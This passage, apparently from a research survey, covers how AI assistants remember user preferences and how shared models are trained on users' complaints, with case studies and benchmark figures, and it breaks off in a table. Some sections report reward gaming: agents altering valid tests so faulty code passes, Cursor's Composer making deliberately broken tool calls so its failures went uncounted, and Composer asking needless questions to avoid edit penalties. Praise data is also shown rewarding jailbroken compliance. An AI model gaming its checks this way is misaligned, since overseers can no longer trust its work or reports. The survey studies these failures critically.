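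Procedures can spread in the same way. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents wrote their own memories during harmless work, and a method for repairing tests in earlier sessions led them to cheat on later coding tasks. For instance, a developer might reasonably ask an agent to correct an outdated test, and the agent might later change valid tests so that faulty code passes. A filter for malicious instructions wouldn't help because none were given.

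One remedy is to be stricter about what to save. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant whose instructions forbid it to store temporary wishes such as "no salt this time". It may record a prohibition only if it is meant to last, and it withdraws a preference when a newer one replaces it. This works well when users indicate how long a wish should last, but "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" doesn't include that information, so the assistant would still have to guess.

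*AdaMem* (2026) instead uses feedback to learn which kinds of information are worth saving for each user. On its own benchmark, it answered 84.35% of questions about users correctly, compared with 80.0% for Mem0, and stored 9.27% less. The paper leaves open how a system should retire preferences when a task or situation ends, which is what the note from case A requires.

### Preferences that have expired

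Most tests of memory would give full marks to an agent that mentions a user's current preference alongside one they abandoned months ago. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score that penalises the outdated one:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, and F is the share of the outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts checked. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one outdated one. If it includes all four, P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 0.25, so the score is 0.75 instead of 1.

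Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems on simulated conversations covering a week, a month or three months. Outdated information lowered the systems' total scores on three kinds of task, out of a maximum of 300, by an average of 18.2 points after a week and 29.5 after three months. The researchers examined 25 bad recommendations by the system that did best at recommending, and traced 16 to preferences it should have dropped. In one example, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent recommended a historical biography.

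An agent can delete the old preference, but this also removes the explanation for the new one. *TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as a record of the old preference, the new one, the reason and the date. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it answered 69.3% of questions correctly on the shorter version of the PersonaMem benchmark, compared with 64.4% for the next best system. For the developer in case B, such a record might show that they started wanting comments in March because a new colleague had joined the project. If the colleague left, the agent would know which preference to ask about.

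TransMem collects several messages that might indicate a changed preference before deciding whether the preference has changed. This makes it less likely to rewrite a user's preferences because of one angry remark. But it counts messages rather than sessions, so one frustrating session could supply enough messages to prompt a decision. A clear instruction such as "from now on, add comments" might also have to wait for more messages before it takes effect.

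### Simulated users and real ones

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from language models playing users, and how those users are designed can determine what counts as a good memory. In the original MultiSessionCollab tests, Mehri and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users three preferences that never changed. When a reply broke one of these preferences, the user restated it and made no progress on the problem until the agent complied. The agent wrote notes after each session and read them at the start of the next.

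This makes it possible to measure how much repetition a memory prevents. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, users restated their preferences 2.98 times per session without memory and 1.96 times with it. When the researchers gave the agent the full list of preferences in advance, users still restated them about 1.6 times, averaged over the five kinds of problem. More than half of the repetition seen without memory therefore had causes that a better memory could not have fixed.

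But every instruction these simulated users repeated reflected a lasting preference, so an agent would have been right to save every complaint. Mehri and colleagues also trained some models to write better notes by rewarding them for covering every message in which the user had enforced a preference. With real users, the same reward could teach a model to store the instruction from case A as a permanent rule. The VARS tests share this weakness, since their users' preferences also persisted across sessions.

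The coding tasks in the VARS tests raise a further doubt. Hao and colleagues simulated users with Llama-3.3-70B. Mehri and colleagues used the same model but removed coding from their benchmark because the simulated users didn't behave reliably on such complex tasks. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can be unrealistically patient or enforce their preferences too mechanically.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people from a university, most of them with a background in computing. Participants worked with one agent with memory and one without, for three sessions at a time. In the third coding session, they rated the agent with memory 3.6 out of 5 for how well it remembered their preferences, and the one without memory 1.3. Conversations averaged 6.3 turns with the memory agent and 10.1 with the other.

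Even so, participants reported that the preferences the agent had learned were less effective than restating them during a session. Mehri and colleagues suggest incomplete notes as one possible reason. A model may also give more weight to an instruction in the latest message than to the same words in a file. If so, people would have a good reason to keep repeating a preference even after the agent had recorded it in full.

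Some participants also felt the agent was less personal when they switched between writing, mathematics and coding, though their ratings don't clearly support this. In the third session, the agent with memory scored 4.5 out of 5 for following preferences in the mixed tasks and 3.9 in the coding tasks. The mixed tasks used broader preferences, such as seeing a plan first, and these preferences may have been easier to follow in any subject.

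The participants were real, but the researchers assigned most of their preferences and told them to enforce these throughout. All the sessions together took about an hour and a half, so the study couldn't show what people would still want two weeks later. A test that separated case A from case B would need users with both lasting and one-off wishes, and an agent that sometimes failed to carry out each kind. The same users would return some weeks later with new work, and the agent would be penalized both for forgetting the lasting wishes and for applying the one-off ones.

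## Training a shared model on users' re-prompts

Besides keeping notes about each user, a system can learn from conversations by changing the weights of the model that all users share. Several systems now do this in much the same way. They pair each response with the user's next message, use that message to infer a score for the response or a correction to it, and then adjust the weights.

The score comes from the evaluative part of a user's reply, which shows only how good the last response was, as in "Ugh, not again." The correction comes from the directive part, which shows what the model should have done instead, as in "Use a dictionary here." "I said no comments" contains both. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat. It classed 26.5% as new attempts with some feedback and 4.8% as repeats of the same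 prompt with nothing added. By that count, about 15% of retries gave the model no new information about what to change.

### Learning from a guessing game

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tried a simple version of the recipe, called ReSpect, with real people. A player and a model both see ten abstract shapes, and only the player knows which three to five are the targets. The player describes the targets in writing and the model selects shapes until it has exactly the right set or the game reaches 20 turns. Players naturally react to the model's choices, for example with "no that is a bird, try again".

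After each round of games, a copy of the model that had not been trained on the game read the transcripts and used the player's later messages to label each action. Chen and colleagues expected rephrased requests, frustration and changes of task to reveal failures. They prompted the model to look for corrections and words such as "not" and "undo", to count the player moving on as positive, and to "lean towards negative" if the feedback sounded neutral. This works because it is easier to tell that a player is unhappy than to tell which shape they mean. When the model labelled an action positive, human judges rarely thought the player was dissatisfied.

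The best version of ReSpect trained only on actions labeled positive. Over six rounds of about 330 games each, the share of games it completed rose from 31% to 82%, compared with 100% for pairs of humans. Chen and colleagues tested the original model again in the last round, and it completed 33%, so the players' growing experience doesn't explain the gain.

Versions that also learned from negative labels did worse. Chen and colleagues point out that penalising one action gives the model little information about which of the many others would have been right. The player who wrote "no that is a bird" gave a clue to the right action, but ReSpect reduces every reaction to a single number.

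In case A, the positive-only version would discard the functions the developer complained about. If the agent finally left the comments out and the developer moved on, the program would train on that response. Since the instruction appears earlier in the conversation, the model would learn to omit comments when asked, which is the right lesson for a shared model. The capitals would make no difference, because the program can only discard a response once.

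The game can't show whether ReSpect separates passing complaints from lasting wishes, because the targets changed every time and players had no preference to carry over. But it pooled the reactions of 33 people, and three unusual players were enough to reverse a trend in the group's average vocabulary and message length. A few very active users could have a similarly large influence on a shared model.

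### What to do with rejected work

Discarding the responses that users reject does more harm in programming. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a coding model on sessions divided into spans, each covering the agent's work on one request. Each span had a positive, neutral or negative label based on the user's feedback. When the team trained the model to imitate the sessions but left out the negative spans, the model's average score on three software repair tests fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Keeping those spans at 80% of their normal weight raised it to 44.4%.

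A rejected action in the guessing game is just a wrong selection, but rejected coding work may contain dozens of sensible steps and one mistake. That would explain why discarding rejected attempts helped in the guessing game and hurt in coding.

The team got better results with Span-KTO, which makes the model more likely than a frozen copy of itself to produce the positive spans and less likely to produce the negative ones. The model trained this way solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, against 54.2% for plain imitation. The benefit was smaller on OctoBench, which tests whether agents follow standing instructions while coding. Span-KTO scored 67.4%, and giving negative spans less weight scored 67.0%.

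Most of the complaints in this data were suitable for training a shared model. Errors in carrying out the work made up 56.6% of the reasons for negative feedback, and misunderstandings another 21.1%. Nearly everyone wants code that runs, so a complaint about a crash applies well beyond the person who made it. A complaint about code comments might not, but Span-KTO treats the two alike. It also lowers the probability of the whole span, including any good code in it.

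### How a hint becomes a lesson

On-policy distillation can target the faulty part of a response. In distillation, one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) gives to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the on-policy version, the student writes the response and the teacher assesses each token, rather than supplying an answer to copy. The teacher can be the same model with a hint added to its prompt.

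Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives an example from training its coding model, in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and then makes hundreds of correct calls. The mistake would barely affect a score for the whole task. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and recalculates the model's probabilities. The reminder makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and Cursor trains the model towards these new probabilities for that turn only. Cursor also used the method to improve coding style and communication.

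Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message as the hint. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer about whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds the rest of a sentence, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." For each token of the original response, the method calculates

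A = log(probability with the user's next message ÷ probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the agent in case A has a 0.6 probability of starting a comment, which falls to 0.03 once the complaint is in the model's context. The token that starts the comment then has an A of −3.0. A token of ordinary code whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 has an A of only 0.1, so the training mostly affects the comment.

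A change of subject has little effect. When someone asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the second message doesn't change the probabilities in the email much, so A stays close to zero. The method can therefore ignore many irrelevant messages without a separate filter.

### Scores and hints together

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines both signals to train OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. After each turn, a judge model scores the assistant's response +1, 0 or −1 based on the response and what happened next. If the judge scores a response several times, the majority score counts. When the judge finds a useful correction in the user's reply, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences. A reply such as "Thanks, looks good" leads to a score but no hint.

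Both signals then enter one loss, which the system calculates for each token:

loss = w₁ × (loss from the score) + w₂ × (loss from the hint)

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. A score of −1 discourages every token in the response equally, while the hint identifies the tokens that need to change. If there is no hint, only the score applies.

Hints can pull the model too far from its usual behaviour. To reduce this risk, OpenClaw-RL writes up to three hints and picks the one under which the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. It also limits each difference in log probability to between −1 and 1, so the −3.0 in the earlier example would count as −1.

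The table shows how OpenClaw-RL should treat several replies to a function full of comments.

| Developer's reply | Score | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't add comments" | −1 | Leave out comments |
| "DON'T ADD COMMENTS" | −1 | Leave out comments |
| "WHAT IS WRONG WITH YOU" | −1 | None |

The capitals add only to the evaluative signal, because they show more displeasure with the last response but don't change what the developer is asking for. In OpenClaw-RL, they can't lower the score because a calm repeat already gets −1, but they might make the judge's votes more consistent. Repetition still affects training, because each failed response becomes a separate training example. Training starts after every 16 examples, so the two complaints in case A would account for an eighth of a batch.

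Under its instructions, the judge must class any request to redo, correct or rephrase something as negative, and must not treat a change request as a "neutral new instruction". If a developer sees a working function and only then decides that it should also handle dates, asking for that change would therefore lower the score of a good response. The judge would also have trouble detecting such cases, because its published prompt includes the response and the next message but not the original request. It has to infer from the wording whether the user is repeating an instruction.

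### Three simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw-RL with users played by a language model, Qwen3-32B. A student wanted help with homework that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments for pupils. None of them mentioned these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the model's first response satisfied the user three sessions in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials.

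| Method | Users share a model | Separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores alone worked much faster than hints alone, perhaps because every clear reaction yields a score but only some yield a hint. In a test with a larger model, adding randomly chosen hints to the scores was no better than using scores alone (16.1 sessions against 15.8), but adding well-chosen hints reduced the number of sessions to about 12.5.

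Training the model's weights was no faster than keeping notes in memory when each user had a separate model. Training did better than memory only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three users' goals are related, so progress on one helps with the others.

The users' wishes also didn't conflict. Each user did a different kind of task, so the request was enough to determine whether the answer should be plain, detailed or friendly. A test with two students who wanted opposite styles would have been harder, because the same opening request would then need two different answers.

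As in the memory tests, the simulated users' preferences never changed, so the results can't show whether OpenClaw-RL distinguishes a passing complaint from a lasting preference.

### Obeying a wish or assuming it

In case A, the developer asked for code without comments before the agent wrote any code. After the complaint, training compares two versions of a prompt that both contain this instruction, so the model learns to follow it more reliably. This helps all users, whether the developer dislikes comments in general or is only preparing a slide.

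The result is different if the wish first appears in the correction. Suppose the developer from case B starts a fourth session, forgets to mention comments, and then has to say "no comments, as usual". Training on that correction would make the model less likely to write comments when a request doesn't mention them. The developer wants this, but it's a poor default for a shared model.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with this problem, in which a user asks for an email to a teammate, then asks for a rewrite in a formal, professional tone. The second request makes words such as "Hey" and "Quick" less likely, and the researchers explain that the model will therefore write the user's future work emails more formally. But the user may have wanted only this email to be formal. If many people share the model, their emails may become more formal too.

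A company could reduce this risk by training its shared model on a correction only if the model could already see what the user wanted, or if almost anyone would have the same complaint, as with code that crashes. It could save other corrections in a memory used only for that user.

Another solution is to show the model each user's preferences during training. Jin and colleagues have a language model summarise each user's past conversations in a short description called a persona. They then use a version of DPO that compares two responses given both the request and the persona. The model can learn to give short answers to people whose persona mentions brevity without giving them to everyone. This matters because, in their sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 36.0% seemed to prefer concise responses and 49.9% expansive ones.

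A persona can still be wrong. If it described the slide-making developer as someone who dislikes comments, the model would learn to follow that description, but the error would mostly affect that developer.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models for individual simulated users. For one who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Adapting quickly is useful if the user has changed their mind, but a developer who spends a day making slides could have 50 interactions with an agent and then return to other work. The experiment didn't include temporary changes, so it doesn't show whether the model would mistake a temporary preference for a lasting one.

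These personalisation tests all used simulated users. Researchers disagree about whether feedback from real chats reliably improves models, and Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) report mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

### Rewarding the absence of complaints

Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real developers. Jackson and colleagues report that each five-hour cycle turns billions of tokens of recent use into rewards, updates the weights, and checks the new version for regressions before release. The cycle has to be short because the training works best on reactions to the current model. In comparisons run with real users, the process made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the developer's code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

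Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as negative examples.

Composer also learned to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it could avoid any penalty for bad code by putting off a risky edit and asking a question instead. Suppose an edit the developer keeps earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1, and a question scores 0. The model then does best by asking whenever its edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept, even if the request is clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

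In both cases, a missing complaint didn't mean the developer was satisfied, because Composer had either removed the example from the data or given the developer no code to complain about. Edits that remain in the code are better evidence, but a model could also improve that measure by attempting only easy edits. A company therefore also needs to track how much work the model attempts.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, and that each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is plausible when the cheating annoys people. But Cursor found the unnecessary questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, and a strategy that prevents complaints will produce few reports.

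Minimising complaints can also favour whoever complains most. Suppose 70 of 100 developers like comments in code and 30 don't. If half of the 30 object to comments, a model that writes them receives 15 complaints. If only one in ten of the 70 objects when comments are missing, a model that omits them receives 7. Training to minimise complaints would teach the model to omit comments, although most of the developers want them.

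Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to cover all of case A, but not to show what the developer will want in two weeks. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These could learn a company's coding style without imposing it on other users, but each would still combine the wishes of everyone at the company.

### Purchases and corrections

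Online shops can measure success by what customers buy, without relying on complaints. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared purchases with corrections as training signals, using logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. They trained a Qwen model to rank the product the customer eventually bought as high as possible. Separately, they used on-policy distillation to train it on customers' replies, with a teacher that could see the reply and an explanation of what had gone wrong.

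A language model sorted the replies by type. In "explicit criticism", as in case A, the customer points out that the assistant has broken a stated requirement. "Implicit deduction" covers requirements that the assistant could have worked out from the customer's profile, the conversation or common sense. Customers could also reject a suggestion without explanation or compare several products. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies in which the customer changed the subject or gave up.

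The table shows how often the model put the purchased product first and how often its new response solved the problem the customer had raised.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | All problems solved | Explicit criticisms solved, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.7% | 34 |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% | 29 |
| Corrections | 27.8% | 60.1% | 34 |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 60.2% | 37 |

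Training on purchases greatly improved the rankings, while training on corrections did more to improve the responses. The model trained on purchases alone resolved fewer of the explicit criticisms, but the difference was five cases and could be due to chance. The model trained on corrections alone did no better on these criticisms than the original model, so the study gives little evidence that the method teaches a model to follow instructions it has just failed to follow.

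Neither signal directly shows whether a wish will last. In one example, a customer looking for a friend's birthday present buys a box of preserved roses. The purchase is a good guide to what suits that request, but not to the customer's own taste. However, the model also receives a profile of each customer, which helps it learn different things from different customers.

About two thirds of the 7,437 training examples were implicit deductions, and removing them reduced the success rate more than removing any other type. They also carry the most risk of teaching the shared model to treat one person's wish as a general assumption. The language model saw the customer's correction before it judged whether the assistant could have guessed the requirement, and a wish often looks more predictable once someone has stated it.

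The success rates also depend on a language model's judgement, because the same DeepSeek model identified the problems and decided whether the new responses solved them. In one published example, a customer wanted only clothes that could arrive that day. The assistant listed several sets marked for delivery the next day, and the system counted it as a rejection when the customer neither replied nor bought anything. The trained model then recommended sets from two of the same brands and assured the customer that express delivery was available. DeepSeek marked the problem as solved, but the example doesn't show that these sets would arrive that day.

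## What complaints in real chat logs can teach

Training a shared model on users' complaints is worthwhile only if the complaints reveal something other users would want too. Researchers disagree about how often they do. Liu and colleagues studied two large collections of real chats and concluded that complaints help in understanding users but are noisy as training data. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that complaints are informative and that the usual way of grading the results hides their value.

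### Finding the complaints

Both papers use categories from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). One of the three researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a site where people try out and compare chatbots, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total.

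| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, I wanted you to…" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. The corresponding counts in LMSYS were 43 of 74 and 24 of 25.

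These figures don't mean that most chats go wrong. People who get what they want tend to leave, so long conversations are mostly those where something is still missing. Jin and colleagues classed about a quarter of all WildChat messages as retries with feedback, but 83% of those after the fifth turn. In addition, the LMSYS conversations came from the 2024 study, which had already found feedback in them.

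Two members of Liu's team independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the exact category.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse. With a prompt that included examples, it chose the right category for 49.0% of messages, up from 22.3% with the 2024 prompt. It found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. Its published accuracy on the easier question of whether a message contains feedback is lower, at 41.6%. The two scores can't come from the same count, because choosing the right category also answers the easier question. A current model would probably do better, but Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to pick out their training examples, so some of the noise in those examples came from the detector rather than the users.

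### Training on the content of a complaint

Suppose a user asks for a plot, gets one, and replies, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request again, either from the request alone (a fresh answer) or with the failed response and the complaint included in the prompt (an informed answer). They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate each kind of answer separately, using 20,000 conversations each time.

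GPT-4 graded the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench uses real users' requests, which are over five times as long on average.

| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, informed | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
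| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench but hurt in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score after training was lower than the 26.0 it scored before.

The training examples may explain this. They taught the models to assume each wish before the user had expressed it, which is harmless for axis labels but not for a personal choice such as green lines. WildBench requests are already detailed, and Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. Their other suggestion, that the lessons only help with easier questions, wouldn't explain why the scores fell.

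Other groups have had more success with similar data. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, and all four improved on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Qwen3-8B's gains were small, from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval but got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding. Their method can ignore many irrelevant messages. Jin and colleagues trained on rewritten answers, but discarded any that their reward model scored below the original, and found this filtering essential.

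The 14,000 conversations came from a dataset that Shi, Wang and colleagues built for *WildFeedback* (2024) by searching WildChat for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. They also raised the AlpacaEval score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3% to 34.9% by training it on answers that GPT-4 had written with the user's complaint in mind. Part of that gain must come from imitating GPT-4, a much stronger model. Liu's comparison with fresh answers was designed to remove this advantage.

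### Why praise misled

A simpler method ignores the details of users' feedback and trains a model towards answers they praised and away from answers they complained about. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on praised answers alone, and a human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had never been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chats would have helped them. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen chats, GPT-4 preferred it to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers.

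Liu and colleagues used both praise and complaints this way, with mixed results. Mistral, which had no prior chat training, improved a good deal with the WildChat data. Vicuna, which already had chat training, hardly changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench, where its score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to 24.3 with the WildChat data.

Some of the praise rewarded harmful answers. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users congratulating a model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised LMSYS exchanges were attempts at jailbreaking (talking a model into doing something it is supposed to refuse), where thanking the model encourages it to go further. WildChat users mostly had real work to do, and the requests that led to praise there were of slightly better quality than average.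 Because praise is rare, a small group of enthusiastic jailbreakers can produce a large share of it.

This problem also arises with complaints, in a milder form. A user may demand an unfiltered answer, and Shi and colleagues warn that a model could learn from such demands too. They told the model that writes the improved answers to keep them safe, but they don't consider this foolproof. However, refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in every group that Liu's team examined, which means few of the complaints can have been about refusals.

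### Grading the corrected answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of users' complaints without training a model. They asked a model to revise a faulty answer, once with the user's complaint and once without, and compared the two revisions.

In the first experiment, the researchers created the faults themselves. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways. It reversed a cause and its effect, swapped one name or number for another, inverted a piece of logic, or removed an essential detail. In one example, removing a condition from a database command made it delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini also wrote a short complaint about each fault. The second experiment used 1,000 complaints from ShareLM, a collection of real chats.

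Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged them in two separate tests. In the first, it received the complaint and decided whether a revision had resolved it. In the second, it received only the conversation and the two revisions, and chose the better one. The last column of the table covers only the cases where the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem and the other revision did not, so a perfect judge would score 100%.

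| Faults and reviser | Fixed with complaint | Fixed without | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, Gemini | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Deliberate, Qwen | 80.8% | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Complaints helped both models in both experiments, but the judge's preferences often did not reflect this. With Gemini's revisions of real answers, 63% of the time the judge preferred the revision that had not fixed the problem.

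Qwen repaired more answers when the complaints were more detailed. It repaired 49% of the damaged answers unaided, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. So if a developer wants uncommented code, "no comments" helps the agent more than "wrong again".

Polish seems to have influenced the judge. Without a complaint, the revising model changed tone and formatting more and substance less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took answers that Gemini had failed to fix and revised them again, with and without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the answer, the judge chose that revision 34.2% of the time.

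Models also had trouble judging faults that they couldn't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the correct one in 87.7% of cases where Gemini could have fixed the fault unaided, but in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. This would explain why the judge did better with Qwen's revisions, since Qwen needed help with faults that a stronger model could easily spot. In an early test with a third reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2% of the time, which fits the same explanation.

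With real complaints, the judge may have lacked information. A careful reader can spot a deleted condition in a database command, but can't tell from a request alone what the user will later object to. Without the complaint in its input, Liu's reward model scored the informed answer above the fresh one in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. With the complaint included, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. In 2024, Shi and colleagues had likewise found that GPT-4 often favoured a model's ordinary answer until they gave GPT-4 a checklist of what the user wanted.

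A better judge is unlikely to make up for missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three judges could tell whether a source document supported a claim. The worst judge with the source scored 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587, where guessing scores 0.5. The test covered factual claims rather than users' wishes, which a judge has even less chance of guessing.

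Still, the reward model in Liu's study scored the informed answers higher slightly less than half the time, even when its input included the complaint. Hiding the complaint explains most of the gap but not this result. Perhaps the fresh answers were better in other ways, or the reward model also rewarded polish.

### How reliable are the real cases?

The method favors high success rates for real complaints, because one model writes a revision to satisfy the complaint and the judge then checks the revision against that same complaint. If the user was mistaken, a revision that follows the complaint still passes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only an approximation.

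Human annotators often disagreed with the judge about whether a revision had resolved the complaint. Agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for 94 revisions of damaged answers, but only 0.24 for 63 revisions of real answers. This weakens the 34% and 54% figures, because the same judgements determined which cases the judge should have got right.

A rough calculation shows how much labelling errors could matter. Suppose both of Gemini's revisions fixed the problem for 700 of the 1,000 real complaints, and the judge mislabelled 15% of revisions at random. In about 90 of those 700 cases, it would wrongly record that only the revision written with the complaint had succeeded. There were 215 cases with that record, so about 90 of them could be mistakes, and choosing the other revision in those cases would be reasonable. But the judge chose the revision recorded as successful in only 73 of the 215. Even if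 all 73 were among the remaining 125 genuine cases, it would have been right in only 58% of them. The judge probably undervalues real corrections, but it is unclear by how much.

### Would everyone want the same correction?

Before running the experiment on real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues threw out more than half of them. They had noticed that some feedback was personal. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, for example. The correction is clear, and a chatbot should follow it. But a model that learned to answer every request for pasta with a vegan recipe would disappoint most people.

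The researchers therefore had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether acting on each complaint would improve the answer for another user asking the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing essentials passed, while those about taste, such as "Make it shorter", or needs specific to one user did not. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed. A human annotator checked 165 of the decisions, agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

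Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, make a similar distinction with a stricter definition. Let V(x) be the set of all answers that fully satisfy a request x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also satisfy a later complaint c. They then sort complaints as follows:

V(x; c) = V(x): a "Fix", which every good answer needs

V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty: a "Spec", which only narrows the choice between good answers

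Anything else, such as a new request or a complaint that contradicts the original request, is "Null". "Make it vegan" is a Spec because some good pasta recipes are vegan and some are not. The sorting model's prompt includes a warning that a user asking for something later doesn't show that the original request required it.

A single message can contain several complaints, so Li's team first split messages into pieces. In real conversations from WildChat, about 19% of the pieces were Fixes, 43% were Specs and 38% were Null. The 19% isn't directly comparable to the 47.9% from Don-Yehiya's team, because that team had already removed new requests and counted whole complaints.

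Keeping Fixes and Specs apart improved training. Li and colleagues built Fixes into the model's default behaviour and trained a separate component to decide when a Spec suited a new request. One of their models scored 69.7% on IFEval this way, compared with 67.6% when Specs also went into the default behaviour and 67.3% when the researchers discarded Specs. They also found that real users gave relevant, specific and actionable feedback in 50.4% of tasks, while simulated users did so in 97.0%.

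The filter largely explains how both sides can be right. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints without checking whether other users would share them, and taught the model to satisfy each one before the user raised it. Their results show that this is an unreliable way to improve a model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only complaints with a general lesson and used them to repair the answer at hand. They found that such complaints contain information the model lacks, and that judges often miss the improvement. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but haven't tested this. Biased judges may also have affected Liu's benchmark scores, but that can't easily explain why the same grader's scores rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench. Repeating Liu's training with filtered complaints would be a more direct test.

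### Everyone today or one person tomorrow

Whether a correction applies to everyone doesn't determine whether it will last for the person who made it. The user who wants vegan pasta may have been vegan for twenty years or may be cooking for a vegan friend. The filter rejects the complaint in both cases, but an assistant with a memory should remember the preference only in the first. The table applies both tests to several complaints.

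| Complaint | Would everyone making the same request want this? | Will this person want it next time? |
|---|---|---|
| "Make it vegan", from a vegan | No | Yes |
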